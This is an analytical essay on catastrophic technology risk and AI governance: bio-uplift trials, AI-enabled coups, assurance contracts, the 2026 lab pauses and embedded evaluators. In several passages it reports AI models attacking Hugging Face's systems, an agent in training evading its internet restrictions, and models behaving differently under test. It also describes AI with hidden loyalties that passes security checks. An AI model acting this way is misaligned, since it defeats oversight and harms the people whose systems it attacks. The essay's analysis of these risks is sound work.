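Bostrom doesn't claim that such a system would be good on balance. He also lists more modest measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff, better systems for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs a machine of their own. These would limit people's power over one dangerous step and leave them free to do almost everything else. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers, perhaps only for a while.

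### Can AI turn a novice into a virologist?

How urgent this is depends partly on whether AI increases the number of people who could do great harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest randomised trial on the question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants internet access and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only internet access. For eight weeks in summer 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

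Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ranges from a drop of about three-quarters in the success rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

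Other results slightly favoured AI. When growing human cells, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

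The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it.

This is decent evidence that AI wasn't turning novices into virologists in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about December 2026, since companies have released several generations of models since then and people have had more practice with them. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who would be more likely to spot a wrong sequence. On the other hand, the trial gave the students a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they didn't.

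Even a modest improvement could matter if many people were already close to being able to attack. If AI raised the number of capable people from 100,000 to 140,000, the chance of at least one attack in the earlier table would rise from 9.5% to 13%.

### One engineer and half a million lines of code

The evidence is clearer that AI can multiply how much an expert can do, at least in software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. He had written the first version of Bun himself, and by 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines. He estimated that a small team would need a full year to translate it. He did it in 11 days by supervising AI agents, 64 at a time during the main translation.

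He began with about three hours of planning with the model and a trial on three files. The agents then worked in loops, with one writing code and at least two others looking for mistakes in it. At first they kept undoing each other's work, until he forbade the commands responsible. For most of the 11 days he read what the agents produced and corrected the process when it went wrong. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code would run until the agents had fixed some 1,600 errors. Willison later found the new version inside Anthropic's own coding tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

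Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of Anthropic's models before it was publicly available. His project was also unusually suitable because Bun already had tests with about a million checks, so the agents could quickly find out whether their code worked. Someone trying to grow a virus or win a senator's vote has no comparable way to check their work.

The two sources measure such different things that neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that, for now, AI may increase the power of experts more than that of other people. If this is also true in biology, the people who could do the most harm are a smaller group than the general public and easier to watch. Bostrom thinks that screening applicants for jobs in certain laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk in the first few years of a dangerous technology, while using it still takes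 special skills. Watching a small group would no longer be enough if later models could also do the expert's part.

### When leaders no longer need other people

If one engineer can do the work of a team, the team loses some of its power over the company. OpenAI's employees could defeat their board in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. Most rulers have also depended on other people's cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will obey him and officials who will come to work the next day.

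In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company builds secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys, and the systems pass every security test until he wants to use them.
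- A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than everyone else.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Most of these measures spread power, while a policy aimed only at terrorists would tend to limit the best AI to as few people as possible.

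A system for watching everyone would be very useful to someone planning a coup. If it could stop 99.9% of terrorist plots, it could probably also stop nearly every attempt to organise an opposition. So the people who run it need oversight too, especially since the experiments on power suggest that wide discretion makes people more selfish. Bostrom proposes that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system, and that each official should see only the information they need.

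Requiring several parties to approve an action protects against abuse only if the parties are independent. Suppose five bodies must all approve a search, and each has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt. The chance that all five become corrupt is one in 100,000 if they are independent, but it could be close to 10% if one president appoints them all. However, any one of five independent bodies could also block a search that would have stopped a real attack.

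People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. Money from AI could then buy political influence and lead to laws that speed up the replacement of people, and the result might be impossible to reverse.

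This resembles Bostrom's case of many actors who each do a little harm. Each company that replaces a few employees has a sensible reason, and none of them decides that people in general should lose control. Laws against terrorism or coups wouldn't help.

It is somewhat reassuring that governments in many democracies treat pensioners very well because they vote, even though most of them don't work. But those governments still depend on the labour of other citizens, who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs hardly anyone's labour, so Kulveit et al.'s argument is plausible but hard to test in advance.

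### Defences that nobody has to command

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries about both destructive technology and the people who might control it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as air filters, faster vaccines, early detection of new diseases and software that is much harder to hack. If attacks are difficult, he reasoned, people can leave each other alone without a powerful authority to keep the peace. He pointed to Switzerland, where mountains make invasion hard and people have long governed themselves locally.

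Buterin also asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolize it. He ran nine polls, each naming a different group, and the majority preferred the delay every time. People who follow a founder of Ethereum may be unusually suspicious of central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

He developed the political side of this in *Balance of Power* (2025), where he argued that technology is weakening the limits on how much large organisations can control. He therefore wants governments to spread technology and know-how deliberately, for example by banning contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. This could help prevent a coup, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities, so his plan depends on the defences being ready.

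Defence is also less fragile than an agreement that a single defector can ruin. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others, always indoors, and that good air filters prevent 80% of infections. If every building has filters, each case leads to only 0.6 more, so the outbreak dies out. If only half do, each case leads to 1.8 more, and the outbreak keeps growing. Filters in about 83% of buildings would be just enough to stop it growing, so one owner in six could refuse, though somebody would still have to get the other five to install them.

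In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, asks how humanity can enjoy the benefits of technology while keeping it safe enough to survive. He thinks people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He expects superintelligent AI to make this happen much sooner. He admits that his view rests partly on intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists find it more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of what matter can be made to do.

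Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what people have done beforehand. Nielsen points out that a pathogen might devastate one population and do nothing to another that is already immune. Missiles are also less dangerous if a working shield against them already exists. People can therefore make themselves safer by building defenses in advance, as well as by forbidding things.

Much of this safety is a public good, so it is hard to fund. Customers will pay for an AI model that doesn't delete their files, but strangers won't pay for an office air filter that protects them, so governments or donors have to make up the difference.

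Nielsen also thinks some recipes may be nearly impossible to defend against. He considers a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth implausible, but he is more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves uncontrollably. The only protection against dangers like that may be to stop people from developing the technology. He also thinks keeping AI obedient doesn't solve the problem, because an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever commanded it.

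Buterin accepts that defence might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that the world might need to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week, and each signature would apply to every chip or none. The bodies could therefore stop everyone but couldn't exempt a favoured company. Of the proposals here, this comes closest to giving a central authority the power to prevent a disaster without giving it much other power.

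### The case for faster progress

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that future inventions may be dangerous but argues that faster, freer progress is the better protection. Its central idea is that most dangers have antidotes. Surveillance of laboratories might stop a biological attack, but so could cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems. If every dangerous invention has an antidote that people could discover, safety depends on finding it soon enough.

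Suppose ten balls remain, including one black ball and its only antidote, and people draw them in random order. If they draw one at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw two at a time, the black ball and the antidote come out together one time in nine, which raises the chance of having the antidote in time to about 56%. Drawing five at a time raises it to 72%. The essay adds that speeding everything up shortens the gap between a danger and its antidote.

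The argument is weak where it assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody discovers it. A person can copy a file in seconds, but a factory may take months to make enough vaccine for a country. If AI speeds up the design of pathogens tenfold and vaccine production only twofold, faster progress could make the world more dangerous. The argument also depends on every danger having at least one antidote, which Nielsen doubts.

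Its objections to a global surveillance state are stronger. Such a state would need to crush opposition to survive, and might hold back any technology that threatened its rulers. It would also want powerful weapons and AI. The essay notes that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's people, while no terrorist has killed close to that share of any country's population. Bostrom, too, acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure.

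The essay also points out that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Many states could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead. Even a well-meant restriction may fall on the wrong people. For example, a ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium might stop companies that want to generate electricity, while North Korea ignored it.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* overstates what Bostrom recommends. He wrote that it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to monitor its citizens, but as a commenter on the essay pointed out, he was discussing a technology that would let a single person start a pandemic that killed billions. The essay allows that more modest international policing of particular technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could do some good.

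### What each side has to assume

| Proposal | Attack | Defence | Central authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-universal policing | A few people can cause a catastrophe soon after a discovery | Arrives too late or doesn't exist | Stays restrained for as long as the danger lasts |
| Shared defences | Remains difficult long enough for people to prepare | Works if enough people pay for it and install it | Is safe only with narrow powers that it can't use selectively |
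| Faster progress | Rarely gets far ahead of the antidote | Improves at least as quickly as attack | Is likely to become a bigger threat than terrorists |

Small differences in these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that small groups have a 0.3% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to 26% over a century. Near-perfect policing cuts that to 0.05% a year but adds a 0.1% chance each year that the authority becomes a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, policing is the better choice, because it lowers the total risk over the century to 14%. If the chance of tyranny is 0.4% a year instead, the total is 36%, which is higher than the risk without policing. Nobody can estimate either chance well, because there has never been a world government or a technology that let small groups cause such a catastrophe.

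How long the danger lasts also matters. If good defences would arrive after ten years, the total risk without policing would be only about 3%, and permanent surveillance would be a drastic way to avoid it. Temporary surveillance would be more attractive, provided that its operators gave it up once the defences arrived.

Restraining frontier AI developers requires much less surveillance than preventing terrorism. Training the most capable models still takes enormous data centres that belong to a handful of companies, so inspectors could monitor those buildings without monitoring the public. A limit on training would reduce the power of a few chief executives, who have far more than the average citizen, and would barely affect anyone else. If ordinary computers could one day train equally dangerous models, enforcing the same limit would mean watching millions of people.

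## How can people take initiative without acting alone?

Even if inspectors watched every large data centre, a researcher would still have to decide whether to publish a paper, and a chief executive would still have to decide whether to stop a training run that no law forbids. Either can consult others first, or promise to act if others do. AI companies have mostly tried the simpler approach of holding back alone and hoping that their rivals follow.

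### Rules for one person

Groups judge well when their members think separately, so it helps to form an opinion before hearing anyone else's. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of a border. When the students could see each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. Someone considering a risky step can write down her own estimate, and what would change it, before showing colleagues the plan.

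Whom she asks also matters. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a hypothetical country where 90% of people share a religion and follow one guru's view on some practical question. Anyone who defies the guru looks like a lone dissenter, even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. A researcher who consults only her own team may likewise hear one opinion several times, as in the earlier example of the 11 researchers who all relied on one expert.

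Consulting others helps only if a person takes their answers into account. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people gave their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, which made their final estimates less accurate. A person can guard against this by deciding beforehand not to go ahead if most of their advisers object.

When advisers disagree, a reversible step is usually better than an irreversible one. For example, computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program customarily tell the company privately and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. The delay gives the company time to repair the flaw before criminals learn of it, and the deadline stops the company from suppressing the report. Google's Project Zero, which follows this custom, reported in 2019 that companies had fixed about 96% of the flaws by the deadline.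 The custom works less well when nobody knows how to repair the flaw, which is often the case with AI models.

She can also rule out some acts however much seems to be at stake, such as lying to colleagues, stealing a model or hurting someone. People are often wrong when they think an emergency justifies such things. Suppose ten people each become convinced that only a theft can prevent a disaster, and one of them is right. If the justified theft does 5 units of good and each of the other nine does 1 unit of harm, a rule that stops all ten does 4 units of good overall. The rule would do more harm than good if the justified theft did more than 9 units of good.

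Another advantage of fixed limits is that other people can rely on them. Nobody can safely make an agreement with a person who would break it whenever the stakes looked high enough, because in AI they always look high. But two limits can conflict, as when an employee has promised to keep a secret that the public needs to know. There is also very little direct evidence on whether people who adopt such rules make better decisions about AI.

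### A result that helps both safety and capability

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer has written a paper with two parts. One is a test that detects when a model has cheated on a task and hidden it. The other is a training method that reduces cheating but also makes models much better at long projects.

Assume, as in the earlier example, that the chance of disaster rises by 0.2 percentage points for each month sooner that powerful AI arrives. She guesses that the whole paper would lower that chance by 0.1 points through better safety but bring powerful AI forward by a month, so publishing it would raise the risk by 0.1 points overall. The test alone would lower the risk by 0.08 points and bring AI forward by only three days, which adds back 0.02. Publishing just the test would therefore reduce the risk by 0.06 points.

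These are guesses, so she writes them down and then asks five people separately what they think. At least one works elsewhere, and one usually favours publishing everything. She asks about the test and the training method separately, because a single vote on the whole paper might block the test along with the method. If at least three favour publishing the test, she publishes it and holds the method back for six months, since she can still publish the method later but could never withdraw it. After six months, she asks them again.

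She would do better to take the method to the UK AI Security Institute than to share it privately with the safety teams of rival developers. She is worried about the race, and those developers are in it, while the institute doesn't compete with them. Sharing the method with the safety teams would be a sensible compromise if she were worried about criminals instead.

Her own employer is a harder problem, because it can use the method even if she holds back the paper, and secrecy might then only increase its lead. To tell whether secrecy slows anything down, she first has to ask what her managers will do with the method. She also shouldn't describe the method as pure safety work to get the paper approved, or post it online in anger if her managers refuse to release the test.

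### Promises that bind only if others join

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if enough others do it too. It might help a chief executive who would like to stop but expects to be the only one, whereas consulting colleagues does not. The formal version is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds nobody until a stated number of people have signed.

Suppose three developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one developer's payoff, which depends on what it does and what the other two do.

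| The other two | It pauses | It races |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 5 |
| One pauses, one races | 1 | 3 |
| Both race | 0 | 2 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, so all three race and each gets 2. Now a lawyer draws up a contract that requires all three to pause but takes effect only if all three sign. If the other two have signed, the third gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing, because its refusal cancels the deal and everyone races. If either of the others hasn't signed, the third's signature has no effect and it gets 2 either way. So signing can only help a developer, even if it doesn't trust its rivals to sign.

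Whether the developers sign depends on how many signatures the contract requires. If it took effect with two, a developer that expected both rivals to sign would do better to stay out and get 5. A developer that expected only one rival to sign would also stay out, because signing would leave the two of them pausing while the third raced, and it would get 1 instead of 2. As a result, nobody would sign. Requiring all three signatures solves this problem but gives each developer a veto. A developer that was confident of winning the race, and so valued racing at 4.5, would refuse to sign, and the others could change its mind only by paying it or getting a law passed.

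Countries writing a treaty face the same choice. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, but from countries that together used at least two-thirds of the chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after the first countries signed it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and still hasn't taken effect. An AI contract could count computing power instead of companies, so that a small developer couldn't block it but it wouldn't take effect without the largest.

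A signed agreement also needs a penalty for cheating, because a developer that signs and secretly races gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4. If each developer deposited money worth 2 on the same scale with a neutral body and lost it if caught, cheating would bring no expected gain once the chance of detection reached 50%.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early conditional commitment to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, and no rival made the same promise. An assurance contract, by comparison, needs a trigger that the signatories can't interpret to suit themselves.

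### Experiments with thresholds and refunds

Fundraisers use a similar device when they promise to return donations if a campaign misses its target. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 Florida households asking for help to buy computers for a university research centre. Promising a refund increased donations by about 20%. Announcing that the university already had 67% of the money, instead of 10%, increased them nearly sixfold. If companies respond in the same way, an organiser of a pause should put more effort into signing up the first few developers than into drafting the escape clause.

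An older experiment suggests why a refund may not be enough. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Dawes, Orbell and colleagues gave $5 to each member of a group of seven. If enough of them gave up their $5, everyone got a $10 bonus, including those who had kept their money. In one version, contributors got a refund if too few people gave. In another, if enough people gave, the rest had to pay as well. The refund made little difference, while the compulsory payment raised contributions a lot.

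A refund removes the fear of paying for nothing, but people can still hope to keep their own money while others pay. Refunds therefore suit a stag hunt, in which fear is the only obstacle. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers also need something that stops them from gaining by staying out, as the three-signature contract does. The evidence on refunds is mixed, but *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) found that they helped groups reach a target when people could give any amount.

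The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed going further and paying people a bonus if they pledge and the campaign fails. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* that such bonuses could raise the success rate in experiments by 50% or more. A government could in principle offer AI developers something similar, such as computing time for those that sign a pact if too few others join, though the bonus would have to be large to interest companies this rich.

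Donors in these experiments give their money immediately, whereas a developer would only promise to act later. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in 2016, but only about 6,000 people had moved by 2022, and those who didn't move faced no penalty.

### Anthropic's policy and its imitators

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, sorting models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. In a statement on the 2025 Paris summit, it called this the first policy of its kind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies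 promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar plans.

These dates fit the theory that a careful company sets an example and others copy it. Amodei, who calls this a "Race to the Top", says it works partly through recruitment. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. As thezvi points out, candidates who want to impress Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked the leading developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit in 2023 and co-hosted the Seoul summit.

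Copying the document was easier than keeping the promise to pause. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon. The policy affected Anthropic's behaviour, but the company had the protections ready and released the model, so this didn't test the promise to pause.

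Anthropic withdrew that promise in a policy rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is understandable in a prisoner's dilemma, but the lead has changed hands about every seven weeks, so few developers would have a significant lead for long. If they all adopted the same condition, perhaps none would ever have to pause. A promise to pause if its rivals did would also have protected Anthropic from pausing alone, and it would have given those rivals a reason to pause.

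### The pauses of summer 2026

Five months later, both companies did stop some of their work because their models had attacked other people's systems. OpenAI's models, for example, had attacked systems at Hugging Face.

| Company | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
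| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Announced by 25 September |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run too, then announced the broader pause and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. It has since released models.

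The pauses are decent evidence that executives will accept some setbacks when their own systems misbehave, but much weaker evidence that companies can coordinate. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week as OpenAI's broadest pause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart training. No outsider has publicly confirmed exactly what either company stopped, or for how long.

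### Who followed whom in September

Employees raised the idea of pacing AI before the chief executives did. They used the phrase in their July letter, which Amodei linked to. On 6 September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios.

Six days later, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies accept outside evaluators, that developers in democracies then agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's, check whether the company kept its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei had previously thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were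 too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. He said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" there in recent weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So he may have reached the general conclusion independently, but he clearly followed Amodei on evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", which didn't commit xAI to anything, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

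On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The outside reviewers must judge whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as it intended. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

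The accord brought in companies that hadn't matched Anthropic's promise. But it committed them to less than Altman had promised 17 days earlier, so OpenAI could break his pledge without violating the accord.

### What the evaluators can see

Outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company is still using only internally, and from poor monitoring, which an outsider can't judge by testing the model. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

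Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the developers it evaluates. METR may be a better test of the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the team's six members have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

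OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four evaluators have narrower tasks.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without prior approval but with limited redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
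| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after similar redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its findings, except results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's will spend six weeks there, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, its evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI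 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, but didn't mention Altman's original pledge. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called that pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that none of the four firms is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which may be the more important omission. Amodei had listed that check first among the evaluators' jobs.

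The programme still gives outsiders more than they had in the summer, because Apollo can say publicly which questions it couldn't answer and how redactions affected its conclusions. Anthropic has kept its own promise more fully, though in early December thezvi thought neither company was giving evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because both have valuable secrets to protect.

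METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests what outsiders can contribute. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei had called for a slower pace during METR's review, so the finding was awkward for the company, but METR published it anyway. He had proposed a common pace, and much of the acceleration came before his essay, so the finding doesn't prove that he broke a promise. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the speed-up, partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

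Amodei's delay to Anthropic's next model, announced on 30 November, is the first of these pauses to begin with evaluators already inside the company. It is too soon to know whether the evaluators will confirm the delay or whether a rival will also delay a model.

### Competition law

An agreement between rival AI developers to slow down may be illegal. American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts are particularly hostile to agreements that limit output. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition would endanger the public by making buildings unsafe. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on making diesel exhaust cleaner than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers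 would be trying to benefit the public, but a joint limit on technical progress could still get them into legal trouble.

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can usually decide on its own to pause, and rivals can jointly ask for a law. They can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would object to a proposed agreement. An assurance contract is legally riskier, because each company's promise depends on what its competitors promise. It might be safer for each company to sign an agreement with the government, which would announce when enough had signed, although Congress might still have to grant an exemption. Under the accord, the companies meet to set safety standards, but that doesn't clearly allow them to agree on a pace.

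### Checking a pause and keeping rivals in it

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they don't always act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. Evaluators who can only publish reports depend on others to act. In November, for example, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents. A court can impose penalties that the accord doesn't provide for.

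Whether an agreement deters cheating depends partly on how quickly evaluators detect it. Suppose the two developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma agree to pause for as long as both comply, and each values next month's payoff at 80% of this month's. A developer that cheats gets 1 more each month than it would from the pause until its rival finds out. After that, both race, and the cheat gets 2 less each month than it would from the pause. Overall, cheating leaves it worse off if discovery takes up to four months, but better off if discovery takes five. If a short secret run could win the race, cheating would be worthwhile even with faster discovery, because the rival couldn't retaliate afterwards.

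Some rivals may also suspect that the pause is a trick. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A pause that keeps every company where it is benefits the leader most. Companies that are behind might be more willing to accept a pause if the leader stopped first, or if the limit applied to a level of capability that only the leader had reached.

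Governments also worry about who would gain. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei supports cooperation with China on safety but wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips, so Chinese leaders have some reason for suspicion. He opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If so, he could offer to sign one on that condition.
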